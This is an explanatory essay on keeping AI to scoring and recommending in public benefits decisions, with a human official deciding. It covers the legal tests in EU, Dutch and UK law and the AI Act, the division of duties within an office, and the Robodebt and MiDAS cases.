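# Limiting AI to Evaluation in Public Decisions: How to Design the Limits and Check That They Hold

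## What it means for an AI system to evaluate and not decide

When a public body limits AI to evaluation, software reviews, scores or ranks cases, and a human official decides them. Benefits agencies, tax authorities, permit offices, migration services and public health insurers handle more cases than their staff can study closely, and software can sort them quickly. Officials who adopt this arrangement want that help without giving software the power to stop someone's income or refuse a permit. Research funders and journals make a smaller version of the same choice when they use software to screen applications or manuscripts but have a panel or an editor accept or reject them.

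In everyday speech, people often don't distinguish between the following five acts. An *evaluation* produces a review, score, ranking or recommendation about a case and leaves the case open. *Routing* chooses which queue, official or procedure the case goes to next. A *decision* settles the case and can change someone's rights, money or status. *Execution* carries out the decision, for example by making or stopping a payment. A *challenge* is any way for the affected person or another body to contest an evaluation or decision and have it changed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) similarly separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and describes an auditable chain from the source data to the final effect.

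### The steps of a case

| Step | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the criteria | Legislators and agency officials fix who qualifies and what justifies a closer check | People |
| Gathering facts | The office collects the application and matching records | Software may fetch and match; people choose the sources |
| Evaluating | Someone or something assesses the claim against the criteria | AI |
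| Routing | The claim goes to a queue, an official or a procedure | Software, under rules that officials set |
| Deciding | The office grants, reduces or refuses | An official |
| Executing | Money moves, or stops moving | Software, but only on an official's recorded decision |
| Hearing challenges | The claimant contests the result | A person with power to change it |
| Auditing | Reviewers look for errors across many cases | People, with software to help |

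Some steps assigned to the software look clerical but can still shut people out. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes Florida's online application for public assistance, whose menu in 2005 had no option for a relative claiming on a child's behalf, although state law allowed such relatives to apply. The website was the only way to apply, and eligibility workers could not overrule it, so these claims were blocked before they reached anyone who could refuse them.

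### One claim in an invented office

A hypothetical benefits office receives 100,000 claims a year. Caseworkers decide most of them from the file alone. The office wrongly pays 2,000 claims a year, perhaps because a claimant left out some income or an employer filed an incorrect return. A team of investigators can examine 5,000 claims a year closely, and it decides the outcome of the claims it takes.

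If the office picked those 5,000 claims at random, it would check one claim in twenty and expect to find about 100 of the 2,000 wrong ones. With a perfect score, the investigators would receive all 2,000, but the other 3,000 claims they checked would still have nothing wrong with them. A real score falls somewhere between. Even in the best case, most of the people under investigation have done nothing wrong and should get their money, so selection for a check is a poor reason to refuse a claim.

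Suppose a cook who works irregular hours claims housing support. The legislature has set an income ceiling, and officials have agreed that an unexplained gap between declared and recorded earnings should be checked. Software collects the cook's form and the employer's wage records. A model compares them, gives the claim a risk score of 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, and recommends refusal. The score is among the 5,000 highest, so the claim goes to an investigator. No one has yet decided whether the cook is entitled to support, but the cook is already waiting longer than other claimants.

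The investigator asks for payslips and sees that the employer booked two months' wages in one month. She departs from the recommendation (an *override*) and grants the claim, but at a reduced rate because one payslip is missing. The payment system pays the reduced sum based on her recorded decision. The cook finds the payslip and challenges the reduction, and a second official, who had no part in the first decision, restores the full amount. Months later, an auditor samples the file, compares it with others, and notices that the model gives high scores to many people with irregular wages. The auditor reports this to the officials who set the criteria.

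### In the loop and on the loop

A system has a *human in the loop* if a person must decide each case before it is settled. It has a *human on the loop* if it proceeds by itself while a person watches and can step in. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) make a similar distinction in *Humans in the Loop* between a human in the loop, who takes part in a particular algorithmic decision, and a human on the loop, who oversees the process.

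The difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop matters when the official does nothing. If the investigator falls ill, the cook's claim stays open when there is a human in the loop, but with a human only on the loop, the software refuses the claim and the refusal stands because nobody stepped in to stop it. Limiting AI to evaluation requires a human in the loop at the point of decision, though looser supervision may be enough for fetching records.

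*Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) uses the term "human in the loop" less strictly than some do. It counts a human as in the loop wherever a machine does the first sorting and a person has some meaningful influence over particular cases, even if the person can only move a case up a queue. An office could meet that definition while its software made every refusal.

Allowing appeals doesn't put a human in the loop either. Citron's category of systems that mix people and software includes those that decide first and allow review afterwards. If a medical provider billed Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, for twelve services where state policy generally covered ten, such a system paid for ten without checking whether exceptional circumstances justified the other two. The provider had to request a human review. In the benefits systems of Colorado,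 Texas, California and Florida, by contrast, software recommended a result and an eligibility worker issued the final decision. Only this second design limits the software to evaluation, at least on paper.

An older engineering model helps locate the boundary more exactly. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different extent. In the benefits office, fetching wage records is the first stage, scoring the claim is the second, the investigator's choice is the third, and the payment is the fourth.

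The recommendation to refuse is harder to classify. A score of 0.81 with the wage gap highlighted is analysis, whereas "refuse" picks one of the available outcomes and so extends into the third stage. Both count as evaluation in the sense used here, because neither settles the case. But an official who is shown the wage gap has to work out what it means, while one who is shown "refuse" has to find a reason to disagree. Parasuraman and colleagues point out generally that automation changes human activity as well as replacing some of it, and this applies with some force to an official who used to open the file first and now opens the recommendation first.

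### Why keep the decision with a person

One reason is that statutes give the power to grant or refuse a benefit to an agency and its officials, partly because agencies are supposed to know their field. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) argues that automation gives up the expertise and nimbleness that justify having agencies. It concludes that agencies should still adopt the tools that strengthen their claim to legitimacy.

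The person affected also needs reasons. The cook can respond to "your employer reported double wages in March" but not to "0.81". Colorado's automated notices failed to explain why benefits had ended, and Citron reports that one family received seventy-one conflicting notices about its Medicaid benefits in six months. In *Automation as Delegation of Power* (2025), which is mainly about courts, Carnat starts from the EU rights to an effective remedy and to good administration, and from the duty to state reasons. She acknowledges that such principles are hard to turn into instructions for software developers.

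Accountability is one argument for leaving decisions to an official, because the public then knows whom to blame. But that blame is fair only if the official could have done otherwise. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classifies the ways human-in-the-loop arrangements fail, finds that many failures lie outside the human's control, and warns against making the human a scapegoat. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum on constitutional law, asks whether a person's mere presence brings any accountability or is largely symbolic.

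The reason officials probably cite most for leaving decisions to people is that people can correct errors. For example, an investigator can ask for a payslip that the model never had. Human review can catch occasional errors like this, but it can't make up for a bad model. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, says in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that human oversight is no "silver bullet", and that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not go into production.

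One of these reasons can fail while the others hold. The argument from error correction depends on officials catching the software's mistakes, so it weakens as the software improves. The arguments from legal authority and from reasons would hold even if the model erred less often than any official. The reasons also require different things of the human. An official who is there to catch errors needs time and evidence, while one who is there to answer for the result needs the power to change it. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop might fill, including correcting errors, justifying results, protecting dignity and providing "friction", and urge policymakers to be clear about which they want. Otherwise policymakers fall into what the three call the MABA-MABA trap (from "men are better at, machines are better at"), adding a person to make up for the algorithm's weaknesses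 and overlooking the new problems that the combination creates.

### Rules that nobody adopted

So far the criteria have come from people. Citron's best-known argument is that automation can also change who sets them, without anyone intending it. A legislature delegates power to an agency, and the agency hires programmers to turn its policy into code. The rule changes in the process because programmers rarely know the policy field well and nuance is hard to code. US food stamp law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of support, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer might well be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the rest. The shortened rule would then govern every case, as a new regulation would, except that no official proposed it and the public had no chance to comment. Agency heads can't readily correct it because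 they can't see it. Citron calls such systems "de facto delegations of rulemaking power".

Her main evidence comes from Colorado. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than nine hundred incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that no federal or state law authorised. The state's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the system's launch to 7.4% a year later, compared with a national rate of 5.5%.

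Citron proposes "technological due process", a set of procedures to replace the ones that automation weakens. People would get meaningful notice of how the system reached a result, hearings would include safeguards against the presumption that the computer is right, and agencies would open the encoded rules to scrutiny and test them for accuracy. Before agencies automate anything, she also wants them to ask whether a question calls for a fixed rule or human discretion.

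The problem seems worse with models that learn from past cases than with the older systems in her examples. Colorado's system applied written rules, so a lawyer with access to the code could compare each rule with the statute and find the mismatch. A learned model may contain no such rule to compare. If the benefits office's model has learned that irregular wages go with wrong payments, the office now has something close to a policy of investigating people who work irregular hours, and no official chose it. Carnat holds that the delegation argument still stands after nearly two decades, and extends it to generative AI, which agencies can use for a wider range of tasks with even less scrutiny of the training data.

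### When the evaluation settles the case

The central difficulty with limiting AI to evaluation is that a person can sign every decision and still decide very little. In an early American example, eligibility workers for public benefits in Colorado, California and Texas reviewed and finalised the computer's results, but the systems still made vast numbers of wrong decisions. Citron blames automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong, and sees little meaningful difference between such systems and fully automated ones.

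Her own evidence suggests that bias was only part of the problem. Colorado's workers noticed mistakes and distrusted the computer, but they had no ordinary way to correct it, so training them to be sceptical would not have helped. While programmers put off the repairs, staff entered fictitious data to get round the faulty rules.

Poland's public employment service had a similar problem with an algorithm it used between 2014 and 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers had formal authority to override the result, but the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to disagree, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions made under this kind of influence.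 It proposes that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating by itself. This is design advice, not a legal interpretation of when a score counts as a decision.

Suppose the benefits office's software recommends refusing all 5,000 claims that it sends to the investigators, and the investigators sign the refusals because they are short of time. At most 2,000 of those claims are wrong, so at least 3,000 people lose money that the law entitles them to, and each refusal carries an official's name.

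Calling a system evaluative when it in fact decides also makes its decisions harder to contest. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues use "skeuomorphic humanity" for cases where a person appears to be in charge but a machine has full control, and they argue that this mismatch deprives people of a meaningful opportunity to contest the result. For example, a cook who believes that an investigator weighed the payslips will respond to a refusal by sending in more payslips. The cook needed to challenge how the model treats irregular wages, but could not have learned this from the refusal letter.

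## Testing whether a score or recommendation already amounts to a decision

Software can in effect decide a case in two ways. Its output may seriously affect a person before any official looks at the file, for example when a flag stops a payment. Or an official may look at the file but follow the software so regularly that their approval is a formality. European and British law contain tests for both, and an office can use them to classify every flag, score, ranking and recommendation its software produces.

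Data protection law and the EU's AI Act set different tests. Under data protection law, the test is whether someone has faced a *solely automated decision*, meaning one without meaningful human involvement. "Decision" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary administration, and can include the choice to send a claim to investigators. The AI Act classifies systems as "high-risk" based mainly on their purpose, so a tool that only makes recommendations can be high-risk without deciding anything. High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements on accuracy, risk and human oversight.

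### When a score counts as a decision

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's highest court, the CJEU, and usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was already an automated decision.

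Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with serious effects. The article applies if three things are true:

- there is a decision;
- it rests solely on automated processing, which includes *profiling* (using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict something about a person);
- it has legal effects for the person, or affects them to a similarly significant degree.

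The CJEU found that all three conditions were met. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability, and SCHUFA calculated the probability in this case automatically. The effect was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. When a score plays such a "determining role", producing it counts as the decision.

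This places the decision earlier in the process than SCHUFA wanted. The court asked whether the score was automated, not whether anyone at the bank had thought about the refusal. Having a person at the end of the process therefore doesn't exempt a score from Article 22 if the score has in practice already determined the outcome.

The court's main reason was that there would otherwise be a gap in people's legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't explain the score because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it. Once the score counts as a decision, Article 22 prohibits it unless an exception applies: it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. A benefits office would normally have to rely on a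 law that does this.

The ruling's reach within a single public body is less clear. The court was worried about a gap between three parties (the applicant, the agency and the bank), whereas a benefits office that builds its own model has both the information to explain a score and the power to decide. But the broad meaning of "decision" doesn't depend on the number of parties, so an office would be unwise to rely on this difference. An office that buys scores from a vendor is in nearly the same position as the bank.

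The court also didn't say how much reliance is too much. It accepted the Wiesbaden court's "almost all cases" as fact and set no percentage, so an office has to choose its own measure.

The overall rate at which officials agree with software is a poor measure of whether its recommendations already amount to decisions. Suppose a benefits office has software that recommends refusing 5,000 of its 100,000 claims and granting the other 95,000. If officials accept every recommended grant and reject half of the recommended refusals, they agree with the software 97.5% of the time. If they instead accept every recommended refusal and reject 5,000 of the recommended grants, they agree 95% of the time. The lower rate makes the second group look slightly more independent, even though they refuse everyone the software recommends refusing. The SCHUFA case concerned what happened to people with low scores,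 so the office should measure agreement on unfavourable outputs separately.

Even then, a high rate of agreement might only mean that the software is right. That can't be the explanation in this office, because at most 2,000 of the 5,000 claims are wrong. An office that doesn't know its error rate would have to find out what officials decide when they haven't seen the recommendation.

### When selecting someone for a check counts

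Tax authorities and benefits offices often use scores to choose whom to check, and leave the outcome to an official. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) considered this use in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), which advised the state secretary for taxation on tools that select tax returns and benefit applications. The advice is about the law, and the authority did not investigate how the tools worked in practice.

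It reads most of Article 22 broadly, so any choice a system makes that has consequences for an individual counts as a decision. It also interprets profiling broadly, and looks at a rule's purpose more than its form. Software that picks out everyone above a certain amount is profiling if it does so because people above that amount tend to present some risk. It isn't profiling if it picks out the same people because a statutory rate applies to that amount, since the software is then only applying the law to an established fact. An office that labels 1% of applications as risky has also profiled the other 99% as low-risk.

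Because these definitions are so broad, the test depends mostly on whether the effect is significant. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers that the extra time and effort of a light, routine and expected check normally isn't significant, and neither is a higher chance that errors in a return will be found. A higher chance of serious consequences can be significant, and so can effects that last, recur or carry over into other settings. If a system automatically stores or shares someone's risk result for other uses, the authority thinks the effect will quickly become significant, and the office needs a specific law to allow it.

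The authority draws partly on Dutch court rulings about the ride-hailing companies Ola and Uber, where automated profiling affected drivers' income or led to accusations that could lose them their taxi licence. It also considers how a type of decision could affect people, so an office can't defend a system by pointing to someone it didn't harm.

The advice is fairly permissive when applied to tax returns. Selecting a return for a manual check is a decision based on profiling, but if an official then examines the return properly, the tax assessment that follows isn't solely automated. A return that the system doesn't select gets an automatic assessment, which has legal effect. Dutch law lets public bodies automate decisions unless they rest on profiling. The authority reasons that the tax rules fix the amount, while the profile only determines whether anyone checks the return. The tax administration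 can therefore automate the assessment, with suitable safeguards, but must state in it that risk selection played a part in preparing it.

This separation seems a little oversimplified. A profile designed to find underpaid tax won't pick out someone who has overpaid by mistake, so that person loses the chance that an official will notice the mistake. But they can still object to the assessment, so the loss is probably small.

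The bigger difficulty is applying the advice on tax to benefits. A month's wait for a tax assessment may be a nuisance, but the same wait for housing support could leave the cook behind on rent. By the authority's own criteria, the same score could have a minor effect in a tax office and a significant one in a benefits office. Everyone the benefits office selects for a check has to wait, even though most have made correct claims. If the office paid them a provisional amount during the check, being selected would affect them much less.

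### The UK rules since February 2026

The UK has moved away from the EU's prohibition. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. They work as follows:

- Article 22A makes a decision solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it, and significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. Anyone who judges the human involvement has to consider how far the decision relies on profiling.
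- Article 22B limits automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. The organisation needs explicit consent, or else a contractual need or legal authority together with a substantial public interest. The article also bars organisations from relying on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of pre-approved purposes, for automated decisions.
- Article 22C covers significant decisions that are solely automated. The organisation has to inform people about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
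- Article 22D lets ministers specify, with Parliament's approval, kinds of cases that do or don't have meaningful human involvement.

Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the regulator's summary of the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". If a risk score counts as a significant automated decision, an EU office must find an exception or stop using the score, while a UK office can usually keep using it with safeguards in place. A UK office that handles disability benefits would have less freedom because it relies on health data.

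The Act doesn't define "decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, proposed a definition in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under that definition, a decision is a conclusion reached through analysis that may influence what someone does next or engage a person's rights. Software that only applies a simple rule a human has already set isn't making its own decision. For example, when a payment machine rejects a type of card that a business doesn't accept, the business had already made that decision. But a lettings platform's software does make a decision if it weighs someone's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour and then blocks a lease.

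The exclusion for pre-set rules works well for a published income ceiling. It works less well for a system like Colorado's, since an agency could describe the programmers' mistaken rules as rules that a human had set, even though cancer patients lost Medicaid. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens avoids this problem by starting from the effect, so it treats a fully automated tax assessment as a decision however mechanical the rule behind it. Offices would do better to follow the Dutch approach when they classify their own software.

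The guidance was still unfinished in mid-November 2026. The ICO published the draft on 31 March, and its planning lists gave "Winter 2026" for the final version. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September, according to the government's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an online advertising report dated 13 November, still calls the guidance "forthcoming". A statutory code of practice will take longer. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to write one, and the law firm Arnold & Porter expects it in 2027 (*The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code*, 2026). Courts will have to take the code into account, which isn't true of ordinary guidance.

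### What the AI Act treats as more than clerical work

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. One is evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, including healthcare and housing support, or granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them. A system with a listed use can still avoid the high-risk label under Article 6(3) if it does only one of four limited kinds of work. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples of each.

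| Exemption | Could qualify | Goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Putting scanned documents into fixed folders | Ranking documents or labelling them "useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Polishing the wording of a completed evaluation | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Looking for inconsistencies in completed eligibility checks | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
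| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions that an official will need | Recommending how to decide the case |

The European Commission reads these exemptions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Under all of them, the system shouldn't materially influence the outcome. A score or recommendation does, because it gives the official a view of the case before they have formed their own.

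The draft's examples of tools for case handlers show roughly which tools are high-risk. A tool that points an official to the relevant law and internal guidelines counts as preparatory and is exempt. A chatbot that tells the official an applicant's age is also exempt, provided the official reviews the information. But a chatbot that answers legal questions about a particular person's application is high-risk, even though the official remains responsible for the decision.

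None of the exemptions apply to a system that profiles people. The benefits office's risk score is profiling because it uses the cook's personal data to predict whether their claim is wrong. It would therefore be high-risk even if the office could present it as a narrow procedural task. A customs system that rates shipments by route, container and payment method doesn't profile anyone, because it assesses goods.

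An office also can't avoid the label by dividing a system into parts. Suppose one tool extracts wages from payslips, another compares them with declared income, and a third orders the queue by the size of the gap. Each tool might look procedural, but together they rank claims by suspicion. The European Commission treats such a combination as one system if its joint output materially influences individual decisions. The same principle applies to AI agents that work through linked actions. A part stays exempt only if it is separable and doesn't feed the outputs that influence the case.

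Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category either. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and a tool for assessing eligibility has that purpose whether or not someone checks its results. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if meeting that requirement removed a system from the category. The human's role can still be evidence, for instance, that a tool only prepares material for an assessment that the official actually carries out.

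The supplier classifies its own system. Under the draft, a supplier that uses an exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, and the European Commission encourages buyers to check the entry. Market surveillance authorities can reclassify a system and fine a supplier that has misclassified it to avoid the rules. The supplier's duties can also pass to a public body that changes a tool's purpose, for example by buying a general document tool and using it to judge eligibility.

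These rules don't apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026. Older systems normally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. But the European Commission gives a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for older systems intended for public authorities, whether or not their design changes.

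The guidelines aren't binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission published them as a draft on 19 May 2026. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so an EU office that uses a decisive risk score has a legal problem now.

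### A procedure for classifying an output

An office can combine these tests into a procedure and apply it to each output separately, since one piece of software may produce several.

1. List everything that happens because of the output before an official considers the case. Include delays, stopped payments, letters, entries in other databases, and any other software that uses the output.
2. Check whether the software assesses a person or only applies a fixed rule to an established fact. If it assesses a person, it is probably profiling.
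3. Ask whether any consequence on the list changes the person's legal position or affects them about as seriously. If one does, and no official has properly considered the matter first, treat the output as a decision.
4. If an official does consider the output first, count how often the result matches it, keeping refusals and reductions apart from grants. If unfavourable outputs almost always stand, treat the output as a decision unless the office can show that officials would have reached the same results without it.
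5. For the AI Act, look at the purpose of the whole system, including any connected tools. If the purpose is on the high-risk list, the system needs one of the four exemptions and must not profile anyone.
6. Repeat the exercise when the use changes, even if the software doesn't.

Step 4 is stricter than the law clearly requires, and follows the EDPS's design advice on heavy reliance.

The same steps work outside benefits offices. Suppose a research funder uses a score to remove the lowest third of applications before its panel meets. The panel decides only among the rest, so for the bottom third the score amounts to a decision. Annex III doesn't name research funding, so the funder may have no duties under the AI Act's high-risk rules. Data protection law could still apply if rejection affects an applicant seriously enough.

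### Four outputs from the benefits office

| Output | Solely automated decision? | High-risk under the draft guidelines? |
|---|---|---|
| Filing uploaded documents | No | No, if the folders are fixed |
| Flagging an incomplete form | Normally no | Probably not |
| Ranking claims by risk | Yes, if selection itself has serious effects | Yes |
| Recommending refusal | Yes, if refusals almost always follow | Yes |

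**Filing documents.** The European Commission would exempt software that files documents, as long as it doesn't hide any, rank them by value or suggest next steps. The office still has to check what happens after filing. If the software had put the cook's missing payslip in the wrong folder, and another program had automatically reduced every claim without a full set, the filing error would have cut the cook's income with no official involved. The reduction would be the automated decision, but the office would need to examine both programs to explain it.

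**Flagging an incomplete form.** Checking for empty boxes applies a rule that someone has already set, and the European Commission accepts that a tool that flags incomplete forms for the office to return could be procedural. But if entitlement starts on the day the office receives a complete form, a claimant who is due €150 a week and takes three weeks to send the form back loses €450. If the software flagged a complete form by mistake, the claimant loses money they were legally owed. The office could prevent this by keeping the original date, or by having someone check the form before returning it.

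Ranking claims by risk is profiling. The draft guidelines describe almost exactly this case, a system that flags benefit applications for investigation, and treat it as high-risk even though a human takes over, because the flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. Whether the ranking is also an automated decision depends on how being selected affects the claimant. A three-day check that doesn't interrupt payments probably has no significant effect, but one that delays housing support for two months probably does, and an investigator who reviews the claim at the end can't undo the wait. The effect also grows if the office keeps the cook's score of 0.81 and uses it again next year, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens is particularly concerned about effects that repeat.

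The European Commission considers that a specific recommendation on a case, such as refusing a claim, plays a decisive role, so none of the exemptions for preparatory work can apply. Under data protection law, the answer depends on evidence of how officials use the recommendation. If investigators open the 5,000 files recommended for refusal and grant 3,200 of the claims, the software is evaluating and the investigators are deciding. If they grant only 50, the recommendation has become the decision. Deleting the word "refuse" and showing only the number wouldn't solve this, because the output in SCHUFA was also just a number.

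### Do the tests catch too much?

An official who wants software to find the most urgent claims might reasonably find all this excessive, because the European Commission treats systems that prioritise social housing or home care as high-risk even though they are meant to help people. The Commission also draws some very fine distinctions. A tool that identifies people who may need preventive care is outside the category if its results don't affect access, but one that also checks whether they are eligible for a screening before inviting them is high-risk.

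This objection isn't very strong for rankings. When an office can handle only so many claims a week, moving one forward moves another back, and the person who now waits longer has an interest in how the software chose. High-risk status also doesn't ban the tool, and the draft leaves out or exempts many ordinary aids, such as translating an application, transcribing an interview, or working out which official should handle a case.

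The objection has more force against data protection law. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens admits that "significant" is hard to apply, has to be judged case by case, and gets little explanation in EU law. A small municipality might drop a useful tool because it can't afford to find out whether the tool is lawful. Where selection has serious effects, an EU office also needs a law that authorises the selection, however good the tool is. Legislators can pass one, and it seems reasonable that an office should get that power only after a public debate about who gets investigated.

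The tests may also catch too little. The European Commission would exempt a system that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits, provided the official reviews the relevant information in the reports. But if the summary leaves out the one sentence that establishes the claim, an official with forty pages to read and little time may never look for it. The applicant can then lose the benefit because of software that gave no score or recommendation. In a busy office, that seems more worrying than some extra paperwork for a harmless tool.

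## Dividing evaluation, decision, execution and challenge among different bodies

An office that finds its software making decisions has to give that power to someone else. If a single department then chooses the criteria, runs the model, signs the refusals, stops the payments and answers the complaints, a mistake at the start can reach the claimant without anyone having had a reason to look for it.

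Two older ideas help with dividing the work. Under the *separation of powers*, a legislature makes the rules, the executive applies them, and courts settle disputes about them. Under the *separation of duties*, which comes from accounting, the clerk who approves an invoice shouldn't also pay it, so that a theft takes two dishonest people and an error has to get past both of them. A benefits office needs separation of duties as well as separation of powers, because courts see only the few cases that claimants bring, and legislators rarely see any.

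### Who does what in the benefits office

| Task | Who holds it | Who should stay out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the criteria | The legislature, for entitlement; a policy unit, for what justifies a check | The model's supplier |
| Running the evaluator | A data unit, or a supplier on a fixed fee | Anyone who gains when claims fail |
| Deciding | Caseworkers and investigators | The data unit and the supplier |
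| Agreeing to severe outcomes | A legal officer outside the investigations team | The investigator who proposes the outcome |
| Executing | A payments unit, acting on recorded decisions | Caseworkers and investigators |
| Hearing challenges | An appeals officer, then an outside tribunal | Everyone who evaluated or decided the claim |
| Auditing | Internal auditors and the national audit office | Everyone above |

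Evaluation and decision need separate reporting lines as well as separate job titles. If investigators report to the manager who bought the model, disagreeing with it may hurt their careers. The people who run the model also shouldn't set the criteria, because they could then change what counts as suspicious just by retraining it, much as Colorado's programmers changed the law by miscoding it.

An investigator who can stop payments may do so while still looking into a claim, making the cook's rent late before there is a decision to appeal against. A separate unit therefore handles payments, and software permissions can prevent it from stopping them before a decision is made. Appeals need to go to someone who didn't make the original decision, because few people are good at finding their own mistakes.

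A town with four benefits staff can't assign different people to every role in the table. It could share an appeals officer with neighbouring towns, and let one person set the criteria and run the model if an outsider regularly checks the results. It should probably give up the separation between deciding and hearing challenges last, because a claimant has no other way to get a review from someone who didn't make the decision.

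### Robodebt and MiDAS

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when one department handles nearly every stage of a decision. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people on benefits reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Where the two seemed to disagree, it could spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits in the second half, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of unemployment.

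Officials had previously done more to check such discrepancies themselves, for example by asking employers. Under Robodebt, the department asked the person to explain. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips from several years earlier, the department used the averaged figure to calculate a debt. It could add a 10% penalty, send in private debt collectors, or take the person's tax refund.

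The Robodebt scheme, which calculated debts from averaged figures without using AI, took Deanna Amato's refund. She sued, and in November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that the averaged figures were not enough to establish that she owed anything. When the court approved a class-action settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), it found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

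People could challenge these debts, and some won. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in March 2017 and several times afterwards that averaging didn't prove a debt. The department followed each ruling in that person's case and didn't appeal, but it kept using the method on everyone else. Because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, other claimants had little chance of learning about them. An independent appeals body can therefore rule correctly and still change very little, unless someone has a duty to report its rulings to the people who set the criteria.

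Michigan's unemployment agency went further and let its system, MiDAS, make findings of fraud without human review from October 2013 to August 2015. According to the claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals case, MiDAS also spread income evenly over periods when people hadn't worked. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many had stopped using, and treated a failure to reply within ten days as fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit, and the state collected it from wages and tax refunds.

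In 2017, the agency finished reviewing its fraud findings from this period. MiDAS had made 40,195 of them alone, and 85% of those were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. The two groups contained different cases, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the staff helped, but a 44% error rate is weak support for that kind of human involvement. The state later agreed to pay US$20 million to settle a class action.

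In both places, the state collected money before anyone had properly established that it was owed. A second official at the appeals stage can't undo that for someone who has already lost a tax refund. The payments or collections unit needs its own rule against acting until it has a decision from a named official and the time for objecting has passed.

### Advice only

Public bodies can divide the work in several ways, depending on what they let the software do alone. In the most cautious arrangement, the software only gives advice and people decide every case.

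Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes how a funder tried using AI agents to shortlist the letters of interest it receives, which number over 70 a year. The agents researched each proposal, and a final agent made more than a thousand pairwise comparisons to produce a full ranking with reasons. This took two days and cost about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process. In a test on more than 200 past applications, the ranking was as good as the generalist reviewers at picking out the projects the funder had eventually supported.

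The benchmark for that result was the funder's own past choices, so a match shows that the AI has learned what this funder likes, which may or may not be the best research. Stanford Impact Labs acknowledges that there is no objective benchmark, and that it can't easily tell whether the AI's different choices reflect bias or better judgement. It has kept human review of every proposal and lets applicants opt out. But its decision-makers saw the AI's reports before they had settled the shortlist and used them for borderline proposals, so the advice affected who got through.

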